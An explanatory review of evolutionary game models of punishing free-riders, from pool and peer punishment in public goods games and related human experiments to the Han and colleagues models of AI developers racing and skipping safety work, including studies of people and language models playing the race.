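# Pool and peer punishment in evolutionary game models of AI races

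## Peer and pool punishment of free-riders: the 2010 model and its tests

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread in a population whose members copy whoever does better. One of its standing problems is how a group can punish those who exploit a joint effort. Individuals can fine offenders themselves, at their own cost (peer punishment), or pay in advance into a fund that does the fining (pool punishment). Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues compared the two in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (2010) and found peer punishment cheaper but pool punishment more stable. It is unclear how far that result applies to AI developers who race each other and may skip safety work, because players in the later race models do not fund the institution.

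### The game and its five strategies

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to pay an amount c into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor r > 1 and shared among the players. Sigmund and colleagues used a version in which each contribution goes only to the other members of the group. With c = 1, r = 3 and a group of five, each player ends up with 2 if all five contribute. If one of them keeps her money, she gets 3 and the four who paid get 1.25 each. If nobody pays, everybody gets 0. Whatever the others do, a player is better off by 1 if she keeps her money, so a population of players who each pursue their own income ends up with nothing.

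Punishment is meant to make defecting less profitable. A peer punisher contributes, sees who did not, and then imposes a fine β on each defector in her group. She pays γ for each fine, so she pays nothing if no one defects. A pool punisher contributes and also pays a fee G into a punishment fund before the game, whether or not anyone then defects. Each defector loses an amount B for every pool punisher in the group.

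Peer and pool punishment have the same weakness. Punishment benefits everyone who contributes, so a second-order free-rider can pay into the pot, leave the cost of punishing to others, and earn more than they do. The obvious remedy is second-order punishment, which fines these free-riders too.

The model has five strategies:

- contributors, who pay into the pot and never punish (these are the second-order free-riders);
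- defectors, who pay nothing;
- peer punishers;
- pool punishers;
- non-participants, who stay out of the game and live on a small safe income σ.

*Via Freedom to Coercion*, an earlier paper by Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues on peer punishment alone, compares non-participants to people who collect mushrooms while the others hunt together. Their safe income σ is more than the 0 that a group of defectors earns and less than the (r−1)c that a group of contributors earns. Sigmund and colleagues need a stricter condition for pool punishment, σ < (r−1)c − G, because a population of pool punishers must still earn more than non-participants after paying the fee G. With r = 3, c = 1 and G = 0.7, σ must be below 1.3.

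### How strategies spread

The players in this model do not calculate. Now and then a player i looks at another player j, compares their incomes P, and switches to j's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-s(P_j-P_i)]}$$

The number s is the strength of imitation. At s = 0, a player switches with probability 0.5 regardless of income. At s = 10, a value that Sigmund and colleagues used in simulations, a player switches with probability 0.73 if the other player earns 0.1 more, and nearly always if the other earns 0.5 more. In the limit of strong imitation, players always copy a better earner and never a worse one.

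Copying alone cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more, so with a small probability μ, the exploration rate, a player tries a strategy at random. If μ is very small, the population is almost always uniform, because a newly tried strategy either takes over or disappears before the next random trial. The long-run behavior can then be calculated from the probability, for each pair of strategies, that a single player using one takes over a population using the other. These probabilities define a random walk among the uniform populations, and the stationary distribution is the share of time the walk spends at each in the long run.

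Under strong imitation, most of the takeover chances are 0 or 1, with two important exceptions. The first is drift, in which a newcomer who earns exactly what everyone else earns takes over a population of M players by luck alone, with probability 1/M. The second is a lone contributor among non-participants. She finds no partner, so the game does not take place and she gets σ like the rest. The next change is as likely to remove her as to produce a second contributor. Two contributors can play and earn more than σ, so her chance of taking over is 1/2. A lone punisher of either kind has the same chance among non-participants.

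### Who wins in the long run

Without punishment, the population cycles from contributors to defectors to non-participants and back to contributors. The long-run shares are 1/4 for contributors, 1/4 for defectors and 1/2 for non-participants. When punishers are added to these three strategies, the formulas of Sigmund and colleagues give the following shares for strong imitation, rare exploration and a population of M = 100.

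| Punishers in the game | Second-order punishment | Share of time held by punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Peer only | No | 102/108, about 94% |
| Peer only | Yes | 102/108, about 94% |
| Pool only | No | 1/7, about 14% |
| Pool only | Yes | 100% |
| Both | No | Peer 306/323, about 95%; pool 1/323 |
| Both | Yes | Pool 100% |

Peer punishers do well because they fine any defector who appears among them so heavily that nobody imitates the defector. But a contributor who doesn't punish earns the same as they do, since everyone contributes and there is nobody to fine. Such a contributor takes over the population with probability 1/100, and then nobody punishes the next defector. The peer punishers' share is (M+2)/(M+8), where M is the population size, so they last longer in larger populations, but they are eventually replaced in any finite one.

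Second-order punishment makes no difference here because a peer punisher can recognise a second-order free-rider only by seeing her fail to punish a defector. That requires three types in the population at once, and with rare exploration there are never more than two. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) describes the same problem. When there are no defectors, cooperators and punishers look alike, and the cooperators can drift to a majority.

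Unlike peer punishers, pool punishers pay their fee even when nobody defects, so a contributor who skips it earns G more than they do and takes over at once. This is why, without second-order punishment, pool punishers make up the population only 1/7 of the time, less than any of the other three strategies. But the fee also shows who has paid into the fund and who has not, even when there is no defector to punish, so the fund can fine contributors who skip it. Once it does, no newcomer earns more than the pool punishers, and the population never switches to another strategy.

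When both kinds of punisher compete under second-order punishment, a lone pool punisher among peer punishers earns less than they do because she pays the pool fee, so pool punishment does not displace peer punishment directly. Peer punishers instead give way through drift, which takes an average of 400 random experiments in a population of 100. Contributors, defectors and non-participants then dominate in turn. From non-participation, the population is equally likely to move to contributors, peer punishers or pool punishers. Because it can leave every state except pool punishment, it eventually reaches that state and stays there.

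Pool punishment is stable, but it lowers players' payoffs. In a population of peer punishers, nobody defects and so nobody pays to impose fines. With r = 3 and c = 1, each player earns (r−1)c = 2. In a population of pool punishers, each earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, about a third less, because each pays 0.7 into the punishment fund even when there is no one to punish. They would all earn more if everyone stopped paying into the fund, but a player who stops alone is fined.

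Sigmund and colleagues also ran simulations outside the limiting case, at s = 10 with varying exploration rates. When players explore about once in every hundred updates, cooperation backed by peer punishment collapses and non-participants prevail. Pool punishers with second-order fines survive much higher exploration rates.

### The role of opting out

Neither peer nor pool punishment gets started if everyone has to play. In the 2007 game of Hauert and colleagues, groups have five members, each fine costs the punisher 0.3, and contributors get a share of their own money back. A single peer punisher among defectors pays 1 into the pot, receives 0.6, and spends 1.2 on fining the four others in her group, which leaves her at −1.6. Most defectors never meet her and stay at 0, so nobody copies her. In Hauert and colleagues' calculation, which used weaker imitation, peer punishers prevailed 72%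 of the time when players could stay out, but defectors prevailed 100% of the time when everyone had to play.

A lone pool punisher among defectors loses c + G = 1.7 and gets nothing in return, and Sigmund and colleagues again find defectors 100% of the time in the compulsory game without second-order punishment. Second-order fines would protect an established population of pool punishers, but they don't help the first one invade a population of defectors. The option to leave solves this problem because a safe income σ exceeds the 0 that defectors earn from each other. Non-participants replace defectors, and a few cooperative players among them can then start a small group that has no one to exploit it. Hauert and colleagues gave the climate as an example of a joint effort that no one can leave, and drew a gloomy conclusion about it.

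That conclusion needs a qualification, and it comes from the same circle of researchers. In the 2010 model players decide whether to contribute without knowing whether a punishment fund exists. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, let them know, and thereby made room for opportunists, who never pay the fee and contribute only when there is a fund to fear. One payer is enough to set up the fund in her group, and all non-contributors then pay a fixed fine larger than c. A single pool punisher among opportunists now makes her whole group contribute, so she earns 1.3 where groups of opportunists earn 0. A single opportunist among pool punishers saves the fee. The two therefore settle at a stable mixture, in which the share of opportunists is about

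$$\left(\frac{G}{(r-1)c}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

for groups of n players. With n = 5 and the usual values this is 0.77. Only 23% of the players pay for the fund, yet about 73% of randomly formed groups contain at least one payer and cooperate in full. Nobody fines second-order free-riders in this model, and nobody needs to be able to opt out. It does require fairly strong imitation (when players copy almost at random, non-participants are the most common type). So both of the 2010 conditions for pool punishment, second-order fines and a way out, depend on the fund being invisible until it strikes.

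### Experiments with people

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, had volunteers play the game for money in groups of five. In each round a player could take a safe €0.40 or join in. Those who joined put either €0.50 or nothing into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared among all who had joined. Peer punishers saw the contributions first, then paid €0.50 for each €1.00 fine they imposed. Pool punishers paid €0.50 towards a "police" before seeing the contributions, and each free-rider then lost €1.00 for every player who had paid for the police. Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only pool punishment, and eight had both. After two practice games each group played 25 rounds, and from round 11 the fines also applied to players who contributed but did not punish.

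In the eight groups with a choice, pool punishment clearly prevailed over peer punishment once second-order fines were in place. Over the last ten rounds, a majority of the group chose it 87.5% of the time, and no round had three of the five players using peer punishment. Pool punishment was also expensive, as the model predicts. Average income across the experiment reached at most €0.79 per round, and it was about €0.51 under pool punishment with second-order fines. If everybody contributes and pays into the punishment pool, each player earns €0.55, which is not much more than the €0.40 for not taking part.

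Two predictions failed. In the groups with only peer punishment, a majority punished in 27% of the last ten rounds, although the model predicts that peer punishers will prevail. This is weak evidence against the model, because defectors were rare and a willing punisher with nobody to punish looks like any other contributor. The second failure is stronger evidence. In the first ten rounds of the eight mixed groups, without second-order fines, players used pool punishment slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicts that they would prefer peer punishment. A caveat to both results is that the same five people stayed together throughout, whereas the model draws a new group from a large population for every game.

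Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, came closer to the model on this point. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. Before each round, every player chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with pool punishment, and sitting out. The pool fined second-order free-riders in nine of the groups, and six of these settled on pool punishment. None of the other nine groups did. Players in both versions began with similar preferences, with 55% or 56% choosing the peer game, and diverged only with experience. By round 50, 63% were in the pool game where it had second-order fines, against 19% where it had none. Contributions made up 88.2% of decisions in the groups with second-order fines and 48.9% in the groups without them.

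The students also learned roughly as the theory assumes. Of 2,850 strategy switches, 70.6% were to one that was earning strictly more in the group at that moment. The theory also predicts lower incomes with the pool, since full cooperation pays half a unit less per round there than with peer punishment. But in the groups with second-order fines, average incomes in the two games were almost identical, at 4.46 and 4.49 units, partly because defectors never disappeared from the peer game.

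The price depends on an assumption about how taxpayers share the institution's costs. In the 2010 model and the 2012 experiment, each taxpayer owes the full fee however many others pay. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues gave the institution a fixed cost of €0.50, split among taxpayers, plus €0.05 per taxpayer, so five taxpayers owed only €0.15 each. Their 125 students played in 25 groups of five. Under this cost scheme, fining tax evaders raised average income to €0.86 per round, from €0.63 with a pool that let them off. Players accepted second-order punishment more readily when it bound everyone in the group. When the group had to take one binding vote for 15 rounds, 12 of 15 groups chose it. When players could move between the two regimes every round, 8 of 10 groups started with a majority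 against it, and players chose it only 35.6% of the time over the 15 rounds.

### Punishment aimed at contributors

In the model and all these experiments, nobody can fine a player for contributing, but real people do this. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world, and in some groups players punished high contributors as much as low ones. In some places this was enough to cancel the gain in cooperation from allowing punishment.

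Antisocial punishment can similarly undermine cooperation in theoretical models. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, took the optional game with peer punishment and let every type punish every other, which makes 24 strategies. Across 100,000 random choices of the parameters, cooperation averaged 34% without punishment, 87% when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished, and 34% again when all 24 strategies were allowed. The drop is mostly due to non-participants who punish contributors. In the standard model, cooperation restarts from a state of non-participation, and these punishers prevent that.

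Sigmund, De Silva and Traulsen, who worked on the 2010 model, have discussed this problem. Zhang and colleagues, including the first two, write that they deliberately excluded retaliation and corrupt authorities and tested idealised versions of both regimes. Traulsen has been more critical. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) call the usual four-strategy set for peer punishment biased because two of the strategies cooperate before any selection has taken place. They also show that the collapse in Rand and Nowak's model depends on non-participants being able to punish and be punished. If non-participants can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, and under strong selection cooperation is as common as with the original four. This assumption seems more natural for a hunt, where someone who stayed home doesn't know who did their share,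 though it won't fit every case.

*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) extends pool punishment to include funds that fine contributors. When players cannot see which funds exist, cooperation falls by about 6 percentage points in a version without second-order punishment, where cooperation was not high to begin with. When players can see the funds, the mixture of a few taxpayers and many opportunists returns, and it is stable against all 65 strategies in the model, including those that pay to have contributors fined.

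## The AI race as an evolutionary game: the 2020 model

AI developers in a race may face a problem similar to that of players contributing to a common pot. Each can get ahead by skipping safety work, but all may end up worse off if everyone does. Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled this as a game, the race model, in *To regulate or not* (2019; journal version 2020). Developers in the race model copy those who earn more, as players do in the 2010 model. In this first version, developers can't punish or reward rivals, but the model includes a simple outside sanction. It also gives conditions under which discouraging unsafe development would leave the developers better off.

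### The race and its payoffs

Two developers compete for a goal that takes W rounds of work. In each round a developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. Safe work costs c and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing and proceeds at speed s > 1 (s now stands for speed, not the strength of imitation), so a developer that always chooses UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds. In each round the two also share a benefit b from intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the two split if they finish together.

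An unsafe developer risks a disaster, in which it loses everything it has earned. The probability of a disaster is p_r for a developer that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time.

Take W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which are values that Han and colleagues use, with p_r = 0.6. AS is the strategy of always being safe and AU that of always being unsafe. The average payoffs per round are:

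| | Against AS | Against AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS earns | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| AU earns | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) ≈ 61 | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) = 30.8 |

Two AS players each get half the prize, worth 50 a round, plus 1 a round from their products after the cost of safety. Two AU players finish after 67 rounds, so each one's half of the prize is worth 75 a round. Their products add 2, but they keep the total of 77 only 40% of the time. When the two types meet, the AU player takes the whole prize and the AS player gets 0.6 a round.

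Two developers each earn more if both are safe (51) than if both are unsafe (30.8). But a developer facing a safe rival earns 61 by being unsafe and 51 by being safe, and one facing an unsafe rival earns 30.8 by being unsafe and 0.6 by being safe. Unsafe developers therefore earn more than safe ones in any mixture of the two, so others copy them and the population ends up unsafe.

### Three regions of risk

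It isn't always this clear-cut. At p_r = 0.7, a single AU player among AS players earns about 46 while they earn 51, so unsafe behaviour has trouble getting started. But a single AS player among AU players earns 0.6 while they earn 23, so safe behaviour has trouble too. What matters then is which population gives way more easily. AS is risk-dominant against AU if a single AS player takes over a population of AU players more easily than the reverse. In a large population this comes down to a comparison of sums, where Π(X,Y) is what X earns against Y:

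$$\Pi(AS,AS)+\Pi(AS,AU)>\Pi(AU,AS)+\Pi(AU,AU)$$

At p_r = 0.7 the left side is 51.6 and the right side is 68.8, so unsafe behaviour still wins in the long run.

In a short race the prize is worth far more per round than the products (B/W is much larger than b), and the terms with b and c drop out. All-safe then beats all-unsafe for the developers if

$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

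For risk-dominance, an AS player has only the half prize it shares with another AS player. An AU player has a whole prize against AS and half a prize against AU, both at speed s:

$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\frac{sB}{2W}\right),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

With s = 1.5 the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide short races into three regions.

| Region | Disaster risk | Developers earn more if all are | Social learning leads them to be |
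|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should act against unsafe development only in the dilemma region. When the risk of disaster is above this region, developers choose safety anyway, and when it is below, a sanction would lower their earnings. A larger speed advantage for unsafe developers moves the region upwards and makes it narrower. If they are three times as fast, the region covers disaster probabilities from 0.67 to 0.89.

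The race model includes a strategy (CS) that starts safe and then does whatever the rival did in the previous round. In a short race, this barely helps developers discipline each other without a regulator, although similar strategies sustain cooperation in many repeated games because whoever exploits them soon loses by it. The unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, both then move at the same speed, and the CS player never catches up. The CS player earns about 2 a round, compared with 0.6 for an AS player, but the rival still gets the whole prize and earns about 61. The boundary at 1 − 1/(3s) is the same for CS as for AS.

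More competitors make the dilemma worse. With N developers, all-safe is still better for them above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour is risk-dominant only if

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{N H_N s},\qquad H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$$

For five developers with s = 1.5, this boundary is 0.94, so the dilemma region grows from 0.33–0.78 to 0.33–0.94. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer.

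### Long races and detection

The model's outside sanction is detection. In each round, an unsafe developer is found out with probability p_fo and loses its benefit for that round because nobody uses its product. A safe rival then gets the whole of b. Han and colleagues don't model who does the detecting. Detection is a simple form of institutional punishment, and because developers don't have to contribute to it, second-order free-riding can't arise.

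Detection takes away b but not the prize, so it has almost no effect in a short race. In the example above, even if an AU player is caught in every round, its earnings against an AS player fall only from 61 to 60. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which a developer loses its benefit in all later rounds once caught, and found the same outcome in short races. To change behaviour in short races, a sanction has to affect the prize or the speed that wins it.

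In a long race, such as one of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round and developers depend mainly on income from their products. Detection matters a great deal in such a race. With the same b, c and s, AS is risk-dominant against AU above a disaster risk of 0.64 if detection never succeeds, above 0.56 if it succeeds in a tenth of rounds, and at any risk if it succeeds in half of them.

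Copying the rival's last move also works better in a long race, because losing the first round matters little. If unsafe play goes undetected, Han and colleagues' formula makes the copier risk-dominant against AU when the disaster risk is above 0.25. That threshold is too low because the formula leaves disaster risk out of the copier's payoff, even though a copier facing an AU player is unsafe in every round but the first. If the copier bore the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.5.

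This affects one of the paper's more surprising conclusions, that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in long races. Safety costs each developer 1 out of the 2 it gets from its products, so without detection, developers earn more if all are unsafe whenever the disaster risk is below 0.5. If copiers keep everyone safe at risks of 0.25 and above, developers are more cautious than is best for them at risks between 0.25 and 0.5. This excess caution disappears once copiers bear the risk, but detection can still produce it. If detection succeeds in half of all rounds, developers become safe even at risks below 0.33, where they would earn more if all were unsafe.

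The number of developers has a different effect here than in short races. The market b stays the same size however many developers share it, while each safe developer pays the full c. With b = 6 and no detection, all-safe is better for two developers if the disaster risk is above 0.33, but for five only if it is above 0.83, and it is never better for six. This effect comes more from the fixed market than from safety, and might not appear in a model where the market grew with the number of products.

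### Whose welfare counts

"Better" in all of these comparisons means higher average earnings for the developers. The abstract of the journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, describes unsafe developers as winning short races "at a cost to society", but society has no payoff in the model. The model includes users only through what they pay developers, and it leaves out people harmed by a disaster.

The appendix considers shared disasters, and Han and colleagues report that their results still hold. But the only additional victim is a safe rival in the same race, who loses a fraction of its earnings when the unsafe developer has a disaster. In a short race that rival earns only 0.6 a round, so it has very little to lose. Shared disasters of this kind also can't change the comparison between all-safe and all-unsafe, because all-safe has no disasters and all-unsafe has no safe rivals. An unsafe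 developer's risk doesn't increase when its rival is unsafe too. If each could cause a disaster independently and either disaster ruined both, the lower boundary at s = 1.5 would be 0.18 instead of 0.33.

In long races, unsafe behaviour becomes more common if a disaster also hits the safe developer, since being safe no longer protects it from its rival's mistakes. Without detection, the risk above which AS is risk-dominant rises from 0.64 to 0.74 if the safe developer loses everything. Han and colleagues count the spread of unsafe behaviour at low risks as a gain because it allows more beneficial innovation. That is correct for the developers' earnings, but it is a poor guide to policy if the disaster also hits people outside the race.

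How much outside harm would it take to change the verdict? At a disaster risk of 0.1, the short-race example lies well inside the innovation region. Two unsafe developers earn 69.3 a round each, against 51 if both are safe. The difference is 18.3, so all-unsafe stops being better once a disaster costs outsiders 183 a round for each developer, about 2.4 times what the developer itself loses. For a financial loss inside one company that may be a high bar. For the disasters that people usually worry about with advanced AI it is a very low one. (Outsiders may also gain from getting the technology sooner, and the model leaves that out as well.)

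The innovation region also depends on counting earnings per round. Over the whole race, two safe developers earn 5,100 each, and two unsafe ones earn 5,133 each if no disaster occurs. By that count, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones at any disaster risk above 0.6%, and the dilemma region runs from there to about 66%. Counting per round makes sense if a developer that finishes a third sooner can immediately start on something equally valuable, but much less sense if the prize can be won only once. The warning against sanctions at low risk therefore assumes that nobody outside the race gets hurt and that speed is valuable in itself. The dilemma at intermediate risk remains if either assumption is changed.

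### Experiments with people and language models

Two studies from 2026 had people and language models play a version of the race. Neither included detection, fines or harm to others, so they test how strong the temptation to be unsafe is, not whether punishment would reduce it.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company, with per-round payoffs from the race model (b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5). A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units. It could then lose everything, with a probability that grew with its share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

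Participants chose UNSAFE 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The last two rates are about the same, even though at 90% two players who are always unsafe can expect about 7 units each, against 59 if both are always safe. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people choose UNSAFE less often and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but they found neither effect.

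The rival's last move did matter, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 2.3 times as high after the rival had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) and stopped being significant when the regression left out first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe move, being ahead if anything went with more unsafe play. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned, and both narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in the planned type of regression.

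Still, people who match a rival's unsafe move look more like the copying strategy than like AS or AU, so Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with AS, AU and two copiers, one that opens safe and one that opens unsafe. In a reconstruction by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026), the model predicts unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three risk levels when imitation is fairly strong. People's behavior changed far less sharply between risk levels. The model fits them best when its players copy better earners only weakly and try a random strategy 5% of the time. This is a reason not to read the race model's sharp boundaries as predictions about real developers.

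Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest, close to what the evolutionary model predicts for those two levels. The models also differed in how much their choices depended on the rival's previous move. In a statistical prediction of the next move, it had 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano.

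These choices may reflect little understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions could also outweigh the incentives. Telling a model that its company's executive had a high rather than low appetite for risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

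Small pilots with three, four and five players give no clear support to the prediction that more competitors mean less safety. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts, so the pilots can't isolate the effect of competition.

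## Peer punishment and reward between AI developers: the 2021 model

Detection barely changes behaviour in a short race, so Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let developers affect each other's speed instead. All sanctions and rewards in this model come from rivals in the race. Han and colleagues leave incentives from institutions, such as a regulator, to later work.

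### Acting on a rival's speed

A PS player always works safely. If her rival was unsafe in the previous round, she slows the rival by s_β and herself by s_α. An RS player also always works safely, but if her rival was safe, she speeds the rival up by s_β and slows herself by s_α. The changes don't accumulate from round to round. After the first round of a race between PS and AU, the PS player moves at 1 − s_α and the AU player at s − s_β. A player whose speed is zero or less makes no progress.

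In practice, a developer could slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it. It could speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. A cyberattack would also slow a rival, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers may interfere for bad reasons. In the model, however, only safe players punish, and they punish only unsafe players. This assumption favours punishment. In Rand and Nowak's public goods model, the gain from punishment disappeared once every type of player could punish every other type.

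### How strong a sanction has to be

Suppose a sanction slows both players equally, so s_α = s_β, and that s_α is less than s. The AU player covers s in the first round and s − s_α in each later one, so it finishes after

$$r=1+\frac{W-s}{s-s_\alpha}=\frac{W-s_\alpha}{s-s_\alpha}$$

rounds. It still wins, because the PS player has slowed down just as much and was behind to begin with. But it now has to spread the prize over r rounds instead of W/s. In a short race the terms with b and c drop out, and PS is risk-dominant against AU if

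$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W}+\frac{B}{r}\right),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_r>1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}$$

The left side contains the half prize that a PS player gets against another PS player. The right side contains the half prize that AU gets against its own kind and the whole prize it gets against PS. A longer race (larger r) lowers the threshold. At one point the published text wrongly states that the condition is easier to meet for smaller r, but its advice to slow the rival as much as possible is consistent with the formula.

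With s = 1.5 and W = 100, the threshold without punishment is 0.78. A slowdown of 0.75 makes the race last 132 rounds and lowers the threshold to 0.67. A slowdown of 1.125 makes the race last 264 rounds and lowers the threshold to 0.56, so at p_r = 0.6 only the stronger sanction meets the condition. If the slowdown is 1.5 or more, nobody finishes, and PS is risk-dominant above 0.33, which covers the whole dilemma region.

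Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it lowers the punisher's payoff much less than the offender's. The difference comes from counting earnings per round. The AU player gets the same prize as before but waits longer for it, so equal slowdowns help only to the extent that delay hurts the winner. If players instead compared their earnings over the whole race, the slowdown of 1.125 would backfire and raise the threshold from 0.66 to 0.70, because the PS player pays for safety over more rounds while its rival has the product market to itself.

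### Safe developers who don't punish

AS players are the second-order free-riders in this model, and no strategy punishes them for failing to punish. When nobody is unsafe, AS and PS players both earn 51 a round, so AS can replace PS by drift, as contributors replace peer punishers in the 2010 model. AU players then take over from AS, PS players may eventually take over from AU, and the cycle repeats.

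This makes risk-dominance over AU a weaker result than it looks. At p_r = 0.6 and a slowdown of 1.125, a lone PS player among AU players earns −1 a round, while the AU players earn about 31 each. Under Han and colleagues' formulas, with their population of 100 and fairly weak imitation, the lone PS player has about a 1 in 66,000 chance of taking over. A lone AS player among PS players has a 1 in 100 chance, and a lone AU player among AS players has about a 1 in 9 chance. The population is therefore unsafe more than 99% of the time, even though the sanction meets the condition. At p_r = 0.75, however, the same sanction cuts the unsafe share from 96% to 44%.

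Sanctions work much better when they slow the punisher only a little. If a PS player gives up 0.1 of her own speed to slow an AU rival by 0.75, she moves at 0.9 and the rival at 0.75, so she wins the race. She earns about 91 a round, whereas an AS player in her place would earn 0.6. In the 2010 model a peer punisher always loses money on a fine, but here she earns more by punishing whenever there is someone to punish. Free-riding then survives only through drift when everyone in the population is safe. At p_r = 0.6 the population is unsafe just 2% of the time.

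It is unclear which of these cases better describes real developers. Reporting misconduct might slow a rival a lot and the developer that reports it only a little, while refusing to collaborate is likely to slow both.

A developer can also respond to an unsafe rival by skipping safety precautions herself, without slowing herself down. People in the 2026 experiment often did this, and Fernández Domingos and Han list the 2021 model among earlier models that tend to omit such conditional behaviour. The 2021 paper's appendix does include the copying strategy CS, but not alongside PS. A CS player facing an AU player earns about 2 a round, more than the −1 that a PS player earns under the strong equal slowdown, so copiers would be another kind of second-order free-rider.

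### Why rewarders stay rare

Two RS players speed each other up and share the prize at a speed of 1 + s_β − s_α. Against an AU player they have nothing to reward, and they lose. For a large prize, RS is risk-dominant against AU if

$$p_r>1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s}$$

Without the incentive terms, this is the threshold for AS. Rewarding therefore improves on plain safety only if s_β is larger than s_α, meaning that the help speeds up the recipient more than it slows down the helper.

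Han and colleagues use s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3 as an example. The threshold is then 0.44, and two RS players earn 126 a round each. But an AS player who meets an RS player accepts the help and returns none. She moves at speed 4, wins the whole prize and earns 401 a round, while the RS player earns 1. AS players earn more than RS players in any mixture of the two, whereas AS and PS players earn the same when nobody is unsafe.

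AS therefore replaces RS almost at once, and the population consists of RS players less than 1% of the time. RS still helps AS spread, because a few RS players who meet each other can displace AU players much more easily than AS players can on their own, and AS players then displace the RS players. If the risk is high enough, the resulting safe population lasts for a while. At p_r = 0.75, a lone AU player among AS players earns 38 a round, while the AS players earn 51.

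### Punishment and reward compared

Han and colleagues compared punishment and reward across the three regions of risk, for many combinations of s_α and s_β. In the compliance region, neither changes the outcome, and developers stay safe. In the dilemma region, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour at least as much as reward does. The exception is when an incentive considerably sets back the developer who applies it but affects its target much more. In the innovation region, unsafe development remains dominant under reward, but punishment suppresses it when it affects the target strongly and sets back the punisher only slightly.

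The paper's formulas give the following shares of time in which the population is unsafe, for s = 1.5, a population of 100 and the same weak imitation. The first risk column is in the innovation region and the other two are in the dilemma region.

| Incentive | s_α | s_β | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Punishment | 1.125 | 1.125 | 100% | over 99% | 44% |
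| Punishment | 0.1 | 0.75 | 4% | 2% | under 1% |
| Punishment | 1.5 | 3 | 100% | 99% | 31% |
| Reward | 0.1 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Reward | 1.5 | 3 | 100% | over 99% | 20% |

At s_α = 1.5, s_β = 3 and a risk of 0.75, reward does better than punishment, 20% against 31%. A PS player stops her rival completely but also stops herself, so she earns nothing from the race. RS players do very well when they meet each other, so they become established among AU players more easily. Reward has this advantage only in the upper part of the dilemma region. At a risk of 0.6, with the same s_α and s_β, AU players quickly displace the AS players who follow, and neither incentive achieves much.

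The example also favors reward by assuming that two safe developers who help each other move at a speed of 2.5, while a developer that skips safety moves at 1.5. For this to be true, sharing knowledge and staff would have to save more time than safety work takes.

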